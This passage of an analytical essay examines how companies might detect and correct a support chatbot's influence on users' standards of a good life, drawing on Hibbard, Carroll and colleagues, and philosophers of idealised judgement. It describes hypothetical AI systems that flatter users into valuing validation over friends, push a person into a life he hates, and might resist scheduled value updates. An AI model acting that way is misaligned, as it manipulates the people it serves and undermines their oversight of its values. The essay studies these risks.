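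Surveys disagree widely about how big the group is. Rhein-Zeitung's *Studien zur KI-Nutzung* (2026) reported in November that four in five people in Germany use generative AI, about twice the official figure. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts use at 31.3 per cent among working-age Americans, well below Pew's figure, and 17.8 per cent among working-age people worldwide. A company can't use any of these figures to identify unexposed people, so it has to ask each rater about their own exposure. A looser definition of "unexposed" would give it many more people to choose from, since only 10 per cent of US adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4 per cent for companionship. But someone who uses a chatbot only for work may still have picked up some views from it.

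Age alone can create a false sign of AI influence. Suppose that people under 50 put a weight of 0.40 on validation, older people put 0.20 on it, and AI has influenced nobody. If half of all adults are under 50, Pew's rates of use imply that about 66 per cent of users are under 50, compared with 36 per cent of non-users. Users would put an average weight of 0.33 on validation and non-users 0.27, a gap of 0.06 caused by age. The company can avoid this by comparing people of the same age, as long as it can find enough young non-users. In Czechia, a random sample of 1,000 people aged 16 to 24 would contain fewer than 100 non-users.

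Matching on age doesn't remove the other differences. Among working Czechs, 63 per cent of graduates use AI, against 14 per cent of people with only basic schooling. The least exposed people are often those without the internet, such as most over-75s in the Czech countryside. Attitudes also differ. Of the US non-users, 60 per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, 54 per cent privacy and 45 per cent distrust of their accuracy. A woman with no interest in chatbots may already have plenty of people to talk to, and may rate friendship highly for that reason.

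One way to find out how much this matters is to follow non-users over time. The company asks them to rate the fixed cases now, waits a year, and sees who has started using AI. If the people who started had already rated validation higher than the others did, part of the gap between users and non-users comes from the kind of person who takes up a chatbot. The non-users who expect to start soon are probably the best comparison group because they are most like the users, but the company will lose them from that group once they start.

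### Influence at second hand

People who don't use chatbots still come across AI output. Pew found that 60 per cent of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, while 49 per cent use chatbots. So at least 11 per cent of adults read the summaries but don't use chatbots, which is more than a fifth of all non-users.

They also have friends who use chatbots. A man might ask a chatbot whether his sister is being manipulative, accept the answer, and repeat it to a friend as his own opinion. Someone else might start taking her problems to a chatbot and ring her friends less often. This changes her friends' lives too, and they may come to see it as normal.

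Let *p* be the share of users' standard shift that non-users pick up in this way. The gap that the company can observe is then

visible gap = (1 − *p*) × true shift

If users have moved from 0.20 to 0.60 and *p* is 0.2 (an invented value), non-users will have moved to 0.28. The company would measure a gap of 0.32 instead of 0.40 and mistake 0.28 for the uninfluenced weight. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people absorbed less of a network's bias when they thought its answers came from a person, so an AI's opinion may influence people less when a friend repeats it. But people trust their friends more than they trust a stranger in a laboratory.

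The company could measure *p* by launching the chatbot early in some randomly chosen towns and comparing non-users there, whose friends have the chatbot, with similar people elsewhere. Without such an experiment, the warning sign is that non-users' ratings of the fixed cases gradually move towards users' ratings, fastest among non-users with many friends who use AI.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

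People's standards change even without AI, so a baseline from the launch date may be out of date even if it was accurate. The company can estimate this background change by tracking a comparison group. Suppose users and the comparison group both give validation a weight of 0.20 at launch, and two years later users give it 0.60 and the comparison group 0.28. If users would otherwise have changed as the comparison group did, they would now be at 0.28, and the chatbot accounts for 0.32 of their 0.40 increase.

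But in the previous example, second-hand influence also put the comparison group at 0.28. The same two numbers could arise if opinion drifted by 0.08 on its own, in which case the right baseline is 0.28, or if it didn't drift at all, in which case the right baseline is 0.20. We can only distinguish these cases with an estimate of *p*.

The method also assumes that the two groups' ratings were changing at the same rate before launch. The company can check this if it has earlier ratings. Suppose future users' weight had already been rising 0.05 a year faster than everyone else's. Over two years, that would have produced 0.10 of the gap without any chatbot, so the estimate for users should be 0.38. If the estimate changes a lot when the analyst switches to another reasonable comparison group, that also suggests something is wrong.

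The company also has to say whether "without" means without its own chatbot or without any AI. Other companies' chatbots would still exist in the first case, and the second is much harder to observe. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of always doing nothing, and they accept that this is difficult to define for real systems. They argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially difficult.

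### Having present people rate future lives

Once the company has a baseline, it must decide how the chatbot should use it. Hibbard worked on a version of this problem after his exchange with Powell and Yudkowsky. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015, first released in 2014), he concedes that his original proposal could lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. To prevent this, he proposes separating the people who rate a future from the people who will live in it.

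A first system observes the world and learns a model of it, including the people, without acting. A second system uses this model to choose actions. To evaluate a possible future, it takes the simulated version of each person as she is now, lets her explore that future through an interactive visualisation, and asks her to rate her own life in it from 0 to 1. In slightly simplified notation, the value of the future is the average of these ratings:

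*u*(*hₘ*, *hₓ*, *h′*) = [sum over all people *d* of *r*(*d*, *hₓ*, *h′*)] / number of people

Here *hₘ* is the history from which the system learned its model, and *h′* is the future being considered. The term *r*(*d*, *hₓ*, *h′*) is the rating that person *d*, as she was at the end of the history *hₓ*, gives to her life in *h′*. If the raters came from *h′*, the system could raise the score by changing them. Hibbard sets *hₓ* equal to *hₘ*, so the raters are always the people of the present.

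Using judgements made before AI exposure answers Powell. If a machine kept everyone's pleasure centres permanently switched on, the people in that future might rate their lives at 0.98, but people today, seeing themselves in that state, might rate those lives at 0.05. The machine would have to use the 0.05, so it could gain nothing by altering the people who will exist later.

Hibbard closes other loopholes in a similar way. Only people alive now count, so the system can't gain by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone who dies scores 0 instead of dropping out of the average, so the system can't gain from the deaths of dissatisfied people. In his preferred version, raising a low rating adds more than raising a high one by the same amount.

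Hibbard notes that no computer could ever evaluate these equations exactly, and admits that visualising a life is less accurate than living it. A company could still do something similar with real people. Before releasing a new version of the chatbot, it would ask current users to rate descriptions of the lives that version might lead to, and judge the version by those ratings until the next refit.

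Hibbard still thought the system must relearn people's values at intervals, whether or not its current values favoured doing so. He expected people to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and thought they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve people's old values. He asked whether anyone would want today's world to follow the prejudices of past centuries.

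Using a fixed set of raters removes an incentive to influence people, but it doesn't stop influence that arises as a side effect, which will still affect the next refit.

### The reluctant poet

Between refits, Hibbard's function works much like what Carroll and colleagues call the *initial-reward* objective, which scores everything by the standard a person held at the start:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ *R*₀(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*)

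*R*₀ is the person's initial way of rating what happens, *sₜ* is the situation at step *t*, *aₜ* is the system's action and *sₜ₊₁* is the situation that follows. A system that rates every step by *R*₀ ignores all later standards, so it has no direct reason to change them and the approach seems safe. Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from Parfit to show that the system can still change them.

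Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it, and by his new standard each further step would be worth −10. An assistant that optimises for his initial standard will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Its influence therefore gives him a new standard by which its actions are bad for him. Carroll and colleagues show that the harm, judged by the person's later standard, can be arbitrarily large.

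The initial standard can also cause lock-in if someone records it at the wrong time. If the system first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will score higher by drawing him back in whenever he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. The support chatbot's users are going through a bad time when they sign up, so an archive of their first ratings could have the same problem.

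Carroll and colleagues' *natural-shift* objective allows for change. It scores each step by the standards the person might have held at that time if the system had done nothing, weighted by how likely each one is:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ Σ_θ *P*(*θₜ* = *θ* | no AI action) × *R*_θ(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*)

Here *θ* stands for a person's cognitive state. For the support chatbot, this would mean scoring lives with a weight of 0.20 at launch and 0.28 two years later, if opinion had drifted on its own. The approach would help Charlie if he was going to question his thinking anyway, because the chatbot would have to satisfy the man he was going to become.

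The natural-shift objective doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would never have tried living as a poet, so he would have kept his ambition, and the objective pushes him towards poetry just as hard. Nor does it help someone who would question his unhealthy thinking only with a therapist's help, because his standard without that help stays as it was. Carroll and colleagues note that this objective gives up the chance for AI to help people improve on the standards they would have reached alone. They also tried forbidding the system to move people's standards off their natural course at all. In most of their examples, the system could then do no better than if it took no action.

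### A filter for actions that make people easier to please

Hibbard's design also addresses systems that keep relearning. Such a system learns which actions are worthwhile from its past actions, so it needs a value for each past action. If it uses ratings from people as they change, it can gain by changing those people. If it uses ratings from people at a single date, its goals conflict with the planned relearning, and it might act to prevent the next update. Hibbard proposes valuing each action by ratings from people as they were just before it, then checking whether the action made people easier to please.

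The check takes the history that followed the action and has people from different times rate it. For each later time *n*,

δ(*n*) = rating by people at time *n* − rating by people just before the action

The history, the model and the weighting are the same in both ratings, so any difference comes from the raters. Hibbard offers three conditions, and the designer chooses one. An action that meets the chosen condition keeps the value people gave it beforehand, and any other action has a value of 0.

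Suppose people asked before an action rate the resulting history at 0.60, and people asked at three later times rate it at 0.54, 0.60 and 0.64. The later ratings differ from the first by −0.06, 0 and +0.04.

| Condition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No difference is above zero | The last is +0.04 | Fails |
| 2. The sum is not above zero | −0.06 + 0 + 0.04 = −0.02 | Passes |
| 3. The sum is not above zero when later differences count for more | 1 × (−0.06) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.04 = +0.06 | Fails |

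Under condition 2, the action is worth 0.60, and under the others it is worth nothing. Condition 3 amounts to fitting a straight line through the starting point and checking whether it slopes upwards, so it detects influence that builds up slowly after an initial dip. Condition 2 would also detect the influence in this case if there were a fourth rating of 0.66, which would bring the sum to +0.04.

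Condition 1 is too strict for survey data. If an action has no effect and the four ratings differ only by chance, the action passes only when the rating from before it happens to be the highest, so it fails three times out of four. A company would have to allow some margin for error. It would also need a comparison group, because the filter counts every rise that follows an action as an effect of that action.

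Better measurement would not fix some other faults. The filter catches only increases in ratings, so Derek's assistant passes. He might rate life as a poet at 0.90 beforehand and 0.10 afterwards. That difference of −0.80 satisfies all three conditions, so the assistant's push keeps its full value of 0.90. Relearning does give Derek a chance to leave that life, because the system will value its next action by his new ratings, made now that he hates poetry.

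The filter also misses influence on how people see the lives they are not living. For example, a chatbot user might rate her life 5 out of 10 for validation and 5 out of 10 for other goods. Her overall score is then 5 out of 10, or 0.50, whatever weight she gives validation, so it stays the same if the chatbot moves that weight from 0.20 to 0.60.

| Life | Her rating before | Her rating after |
|---|---|---|
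| Her own (*V* = 5, *G* = 5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A sociable life (*V* = 4, *G* = 7) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| An isolated, validated life (*V* = 8, *G* = 3) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every difference for her own life is zero, so the chatbot's actions pass all three conditions. But she now ranks the sociable life, which she used to prefer to both of the others, below the isolated one, and the next refit will learn that ranking from her. This kind of change is plausible, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with time spent with others. The company could catch it by running the before-and-after comparison on its whole set of fixed cases as well as on the lives people actually lead.

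A wider comparison would make another problem worse, because good education also changes ratings. Suppose a student rates a year with a lot of mathematics at 0.50 before it begins. An AI tutor teaches her well, she comes to enjoy the subject, and afterwards she rates the same year at 0.70. The difference of +0.20 fails every condition, so the tutor's work scores 0, the lowest value on the scale, and leaving her alone would have scored better. This is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's case for relearning, which was that people would become better educated and their values would rightly change as they did.

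The filter gives the tutor the same score as a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because in both cases people end up happier with what the system did. To treat the two systems differently, the company would need to know why each person changed their mind, and whether they would stand by the change if they understood how it came about.

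## Using idealised or reflective judgement

Two of the support chatbot's users now rate their friendships lower than they used to, although their friends' behaviour hasn't changed. Nina spent a year with a version of the chatbot that agreed with everything she said. Her friends interrupt, disagree and take a day to reply, and she now finds them hard work. Omar had a version that asked questions. He used to count anyone who turned up as a good friend, until the chatbot asked whether he would want his sister's friends to mock her the way his mock him. He decided that a good friend doesn't humiliate you. The company sees the same fall in ratings from both users, but most people would call Omar's change learning and suspect that Nina's is a distortion.

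*Idealised judgement* is what a person would judge under improved conditions, such as fuller information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Using it, the company could treat the two users differently, which it cannot do with a baseline from before they used the chatbot. The company should correct for Nina's change if she would value her friends more again after thinking it through, and keep Omar's if he would stand by it. It is hard to decide which conditions improve a judgement, and then to find out what someone would say under them.

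### Advice from a better-informed self

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her. Cases like this have led many philosophers to identify a person's good with what an informed version of her would want. Rosati (1995) calls such theories *Ideal Advisor* accounts.

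Richard Brandt's version, in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, is a procedure he misleadingly calls cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Desires that would survive this are rational, and the rest are irrational. Brandt rules out the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, because each could introduce someone else's values. Nina, for example, might remind herself whenever she is about to cancel on a friend that the chatbot would have agreed with anyone. If her desire for validation would fade as a result, it is irrational. The procedure would not allow the chatbot to use praise to talk her out of that desire, because praise is a reward.

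Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separates the adviser from the person advised. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

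The two steps matter because informed people have different needs from uninformed people. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and another contributor gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She benefits from looking up the times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and have no wish to look.

Nina-Plus would know why the chatbot agreed so readily and what ten years with it, or with her friends, would be like. She would also know Nina's circumstances. If Nina could not leave the house and her friends had moved abroad, Nina-Plus might want her to keep valuing the chatbot. Railton accepts that some people may need unappetising things to flourish, and he warns against wishful thinking about this. So a company that is sure friends matter most cannot assume that Nina-Plus would agree.

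David Enoch has questioned whether a theory that grounds a person's good in her desires has any reason to correct those desires. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate view of their options, much as cleansing the palate between flavours helps someone tell which ice cream they like best. He adds that a good tasting can be double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards the answer they want. By the same reasoning, the company should fix its procedure for reflection before it knows how much weight the results will give to validation. If it adjusts the instructions until users favour friends, the results will only reflect the company's own opinion.

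### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* works without an imaginary adviser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, it starts from a person's considered judgements, made when she is reasonably well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would account for these judgements and, where the two conflict, revises one or the other until they agree. The narrow version only makes her initial judgements more coherent. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology, and she may revise anything.

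Nina might begin with the principle that a good friend makes you feel understood. But she also thinks a woman was being a good friend when she told Nina's sister an unwelcome truth about the sister's boyfriend, though the sister did not feel understood at all. To reconcile the two, Nina might decide that a good friend cares about you even when that means disagreeing with you, and so give less weight to feeling understood. Or she might keep her principle and decide that the woman was a bad friend.

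Rawls suggested leaving out judgements that people make with little confidence, which is risky if those people have already been influenced. The encyclopedia describes a person with far-right commitments who still finds equality faintly appealing. Leaving out his hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have changed his mind. Nina may now be sure about validation and hesitant about friendship, so the same filter could remove what is left of her old standard.

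As another safeguard, Norman Daniels proposed that the background theories supporting a principle should not rest on the same judgements that the principle was built to fit. Suppose Nina defends her standard with the theory that people who disagree with you do not care about you. If she believes this only because her friends now feel unsatisfying, the theory gives her standard no extra support.

### How far to extrapolate

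In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to specify what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his *volition*, what he would want if he knew the facts, is to have B. Yudkowsky's answer for humanity, coherent extrapolated volition, is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, insofar as their wishes would converge. It also includes their wishes about how to do the extrapolating.

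Yudkowsky offered three rough measures for judging when to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, and *muddle* is how much they contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The distance is short if Nina would readily agree to put less weight on validation once she was told that the chatbot agrees with everybody, medium if she would need long education and argument first, and long if she would find the conclusion impossible to understand.

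Yudkowsky thought that someone helping another person should go only as far as that person would readily agree to. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He wanted an AI to be much readier to rule out an action than to take one on the basis of a distant or uncertain extrapolation of what people would want. The company could follow both rules by using idealised judgement mainly as a reason not to raise the weight on validation, and by treating a user's informed refusal as final.

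The phrase "grown up further together" is less clear for someone like Nina. Yudkowsky included social influence because nobody develops alone, but allowed that some kinds of influence might not be worth extrapolating. Someone has to decide whether Nina's imagined development includes ten more years with the chatbot. If it does, it may lead her further away from her friends.

### Three tests for Nina and Omar

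One way to tell learning from distortion is to ask whether the person would endorse the change if she knew how it came about. Nina would find out that the chatbot took her side in almost every conversation and would have taken her friend's side if the friend had been typing. She may well feel cheated. Omar would find out that the chatbot asked him a question and he answered it, and he would probably be content.

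The test can also give the wrong answer. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses the assistant's influence. Omar, by contrast, might reject a sound conclusion because he is embarrassed that a chatbot led him to it.

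Checking people's desires against their desires about what to desire also leads to a regress. Nanay (2019) points out in *The Infection Nature of Beliefs* that these second-order desires are themselves desires, so a person can catch them from others like any other. A third layer of desires to check the second would be no safer. The company could avoid some of this by asking people, before they first use the chatbot, which kinds of influence they would accept. A new user might accept being persuaded by facts but not by flattery. But she can't foresee every case, and Omar might have said on his first day that he didn't want a machine's opinion of his friends.

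Another test is whether the new standard would survive contrary evidence. This works well when the standard rests on a belief. If Nina values validation because she thinks that whoever agrees with her understands her best, she has a reason to reconsider once she learns that the chatbot agrees with everyone. But no fact directly refutes a weight of 0.60. The test also favours standards that are stubbornly held. Brandt admitted that desires learned firmly at an early age may resist any amount of information, and that his definition makes them rational. Sennett objects that the definition would then count an alcoholic's craving as rational if it survives the loss of his job and family. The standard of someone who grew up with a flattering chatbot could pass just as easily, while Omar, who is newly convinced and unsure of himself, might abandon his the first time a friend disagrees.

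The last test is whether the influence bypassed the person's reasoning. Nina's chatbot gave her so much validation that anything less felt poor, without ever arguing that validation matters. Omar had a question that he could have answered either way. This test separates the two cases better than the others do, but plenty of good influence doesn't work by argument. A good tutor, for example, brings a student to love mathematics mostly through practice. A chatbot could also mislead Nina through her reasoning, for example by listing 12 real occasions when a friend let her down and none when the friend helped.

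Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy might not correct for AI's influence. It relies heavily on repetition and vividness, and *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt seems to conflate conditioning with rational deliberation. A company that showed Nina vivid pictures of lonely people every morning might lower the weight she gives to validation without giving her any better reason than the chatbot gave her for raising it.

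### People who have learned to want less

Long before chatbots, philosophers and economists debated a similar problem, that people may come to want only what their circumstances allow. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive* when they form without the person's awareness, rather than through a deliberate effort to want what one can get. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country keeps what she learned when she moves back, whereas the fox would presumably want the grapes again once he could reach them.

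If the chatbot crowded out Nina's friends and she then decided they weren't worth seeing, her new standard looks like sour grapes. Taking the chatbot away for a while would give some evidence of whether it is, because a merely adaptive standard should revert. But reverting wouldn't prove that the old standard was right, because without the chatbot she needs her friends and could be adapting to that instead.

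Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against measuring wellbeing by satisfaction or desire. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, and Sen did not believe the widows were healthier. A policymaker using a criterion fitted to such answers would send help to the widowers rather than the widows.

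In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not see their condition as unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Like Omar, they became less satisfied through outside influence, and Nussbaum counts this as progress. A company that treated their earlier contentment as the uninfluenced truth would have corrected in the wrong direction.

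Sen and Nussbaum can say this because they judge a life partly by what a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished. Nussbaum lists the central capabilities, so the diagnosis depends on whether her list is right, and an outsider could dismiss any preference he dislikes as adaptive. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are worth pursuing, depending on how the person herself appraises them. A patient who values relationships more after an accident has also adapted, and few people would want to correct her preference.

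### Whether one adviser can compare different lives

Rosati doubts that an Ideal Advisor is possible. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes her example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Nina-Plus would likewise need to be patient enough to find old friends rewarding and impatient enough to find a chatbot a relief.

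Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to *full* information. They would not apply to an adviser who knew everything Nina is capable of knowing. Such an adviser is also closer to what a company could approximate.

In 1994 Sobel raised related objections, which crazy88's post applies to Yudkowsky's proposal. If people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life biases their judgement of the next, the adviser might have to live each life in turn, with her memory erased in between. When all her memories come back, she might go mad, or be unable to judge fairly the lives she led without them.

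Sobel also suggested that an adviser used to perfection could conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. A milder version of this may have happened to Nina, who compares her friends with something that never gets tired or bored. Idealising a person could therefore recreate the distortion it is meant to remove. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations we idealise away help shape our capacity to value things. For example, someone who never felt lonely or needed forgiveness might not see much point in friends.

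The post's answer is a *parliament*, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Nina, developed from different starting dates and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. Nobody would need to live every life or lose her memory, but no member could compare all the lives from experience. The outcome also depends on which versions are included. If most come from after Nina's year with the chatbot, they will probably vote for something near 0.60.

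Rosati also questions whether Nina-Plus's wants have any authority over Nina. A chocolate-hater has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it, and Nina may likewise have no reason to care what Nina-Plus wants. Norlin thinks whether people would care is an empirical question. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Nina still wants to be a loyal friend, advice based on this ideal appeals to something she already cares about.

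### Reflection that keeps the induced standard

Rawls accepted that where people end up may depend on the judgements they start with and the course their reflection takes. Nina could reflect carefully and arrive at a consistent defence of the standard she picked up from the chatbot. Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories in general fail to capture the intuition that informed desires are better, because they are based on the desires that information causes people to have.

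According to Railton, a large change in belief can be broken into small ones whose effects on desire we can predict, and people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If this convergence were complete, Nina and someone who had never used a chatbot would want similar things once they knew the same facts. But this depends on the order of the changes making no difference, which Railton calls a big "if". There is evidence that order matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

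When two people reach different reflective equilibria, T. M. Scanlon recommends finding where their reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision at that point. The company could do this with Nina and a non-user of the same age. If they diverged because Nina believed the chatbot had singled her out for approval, there is a mistake to correct. If each made reasonable choices throughout, both standards may be acceptable, and the company has no basis for calling either a distortion.

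### Predicting a verdict that nobody will give

Nobody can interview Nina-Plus, so someone has to predict her answers. In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might do this. The AI would build a model that predicts a person's decisions. It would then separate her ultimate values from her beliefs about the world, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. If she is about to drink bleach because she thinks it is water, the corrected model would predict that she chooses water instead. Yudkowsky grants that an accurate model of a human would be messy and that extracting coherent advice from it would not be trivial.

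It is also difficult to separate values from beliefs. Suppose Nina gives a 6 to the isolated life, with *V* = 8 for validation and *G* = 3 for other goods. She may put a weight of 0.60 on validation. Or she may have kept her old weight of 0.20 and assumed that the isolated woman has a chatbot for a close friend, which in Nina's eyes raises *G* to 5.5:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 6

If the AI removes that assumption, the corrected rating is 4. If it decides that the 6 reflects Nina's values, the rating stays at 6. Her ratings of other lives can help settle which model is right. But whether a chatbot can be a close friend is partly a question of value, so the AI has to take a position on that before it can call the assumption a mistake. If developers trained the AI on feedback from users like Nina, it may tend to agree with her.

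The company can test the prediction by choosing conditions that people can reach. For example, an AI could predict what each user will say after two weeks of reflection, and a random sample of users could then spend two weeks reflecting. Comparing their answers with the predictions would check the AI's accuracy, but only for modest improvements in judgement.

### Choosing a privileged standard

Carroll and colleagues include idealised judgement in their comparison of objectives, under the name *privileged reward*:

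maximise the expected value of Σₜ *R*_θ\*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*)

Here the designers treat the evaluations of one cognitive state, θ\*, as correct and use them to score every step, whatever the person thinks at the time. Examples include coherent extrapolated volition and correcting for people's cognitive biases.

The choice of θ\* can decide whether flattery counts as help. Suppose a flattering reply adds 2 points to a user's *V* but costs her 1 point of *G*, because she rings a friend less often. Her score changes by

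2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1

At a weight of 0.20 this is a loss of 0.4, and at 0.60 it is a gain of 0.8. The sign changes at a weight of one third, so an idealised weight of 0.30 would discourage the reply and one of 0.35 would encourage it.

The ratings don't identify the right θ\*. A company that picks what Nina would think after two weeks with the full record has already decided that this verdict should override her present one, and has decided which influences count as errors. It can't avoid the choice by using her present judgement, because that privileges another standard. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* defends a view closer to relying on present judgement. It argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. That seems right for Derek, who hates being a poet, but less so for Bob, who is glad to be a conspiracy theorist.

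A system can push people away from θ\* even when θ\* is well chosen. If Derek's idealised self still wanted him to be a poet, the system would push him into a life he then hated. The formula also cannot directly express a wish about influence itself, such as Nina's wish that nobody change her mind by flattering her.

Carroll and colleagues propose an alternative for designers who don't want to pick one standard. Under it, the system may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. The flattering reply fails because it is a loss at the weight of 0.20. Helping Nina arrange a dinner that adds a point to both *V* and *G* passes at any weight. But when the standards differ sharply, doing nothing may be the only option left.

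### Having real users think again

The simplest way to approximate idealised judgement is for the company to ask users to rate the fixed cases again two weeks later, on a calm day. This removes the effect of passing moods but may not undo a change in users' standards, since the shifts in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues measured had not faded after about two weeks. If Nina keeps using the chatbot in the meantime, she is also exposed to its influence for another two weeks.

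The company could have users read the best arguments for and against giving validation more weight, along with a record of how often the chatbot had agreed with them. A warning alone is probably not enough, since warning labels in the trial by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right. The three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included an AI that challenged people's views, which is closer to assisted reflection. Neither trial had people weigh arguments about what makes a life go well and then rate the same lives again.

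Structured reflection could borrow from Rawls. Nina rates a life as if it were her own, then as if it were her daughter's, and explains any difference. She writes down a principle that fits her ratings, looks at cases where it gives a result she dislikes, and revises either the principle or her rating of the case, whichever she trusts less. An AI could ask the questions patiently and at low cost, but it might also influence her answers. The company should use a different system from the one Nina confides in, and give a random half of users a written questionnaire instead.

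To see how much the starting point matters, the company can put users and a matched group of non-users through the same exercise. These results are invented:

| Group | Weight on validation before | Weight after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Non-users | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Reflection has removed five eighths of the gap. If both groups kept moving in the same proportions, they would meet at 0.44. The rise among non-users suggests that users may have learned something about the value of feeling heard, which a baseline of 0.20 would leave out.

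But the reading material might have moved both groups towards its writers' opinion. Railton noticed the general problem that giving people the information they need to idealise their interests may disturb what we are trying to measure. The company can check for this by commissioning one set of arguments from people who prize friendship and another from people who prize validation, then assigning the sets at random and shuffling the order. It also needs a group that rates the cases twice with nothing to read, because ratings change on their own. If users and non-users converge near 0.44 whichever set they read, the result deserves some weight. If they converge at 0.30 with one set and 0.55 with the other, the result depends largely on who wrote the arguments.

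If an AI found people's extrapolated wishes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wanted it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. The company could likewise set a limit, before the exercise, on how far apart the results may be. If they exceed it, the company would treat reflection as having given no answer.

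## Using bodily signals

Nina now tells the chatbot company that her life is going well. Her answer depends on her standard for a good life, which the chatbot may have changed. The company can measure her pulse, sleep and stress hormones without relying on that standard, so they might show something that her ratings no longer do. A *physiological anchor* is a bodily or neural measurement that a company uses to check reported wellbeing. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes signals such as pulse and sweating as involuntary, and less open to conscious control than faces and voices.

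An anchor has to track how well people's lives are going, and it has to keep doing so after AI has influenced them.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it reflects | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Movements of the facial muscles | Seconds |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and pace of speech | Seconds |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | Seconds |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | Minutes, or weeks if averaged |
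| Brain activity | Electrical signals at the scalp (EEG) or changes in blood oxygen (functional MRI) | Under a second to several seconds |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone | How strongly the body's stress system has been working | Minutes to hours in saliva, about a month per centimetre of hair |
| Sleep | How long and how well someone sleeps | Nights to months |
| Inflammatory proteins in blood | Activity of the immune system | Days, or years if repeated |

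Researchers usually describe feelings by their *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and *arousal* (how activated the person is). According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate, the startle reflex and facial muscles are more specific to valence, while skin conductance and pupil size are more specific to arousal. A company that cares about wellbeing mostly needs to measure valence, because panic and delight can both involve high arousal.

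### Faces and nervous systems

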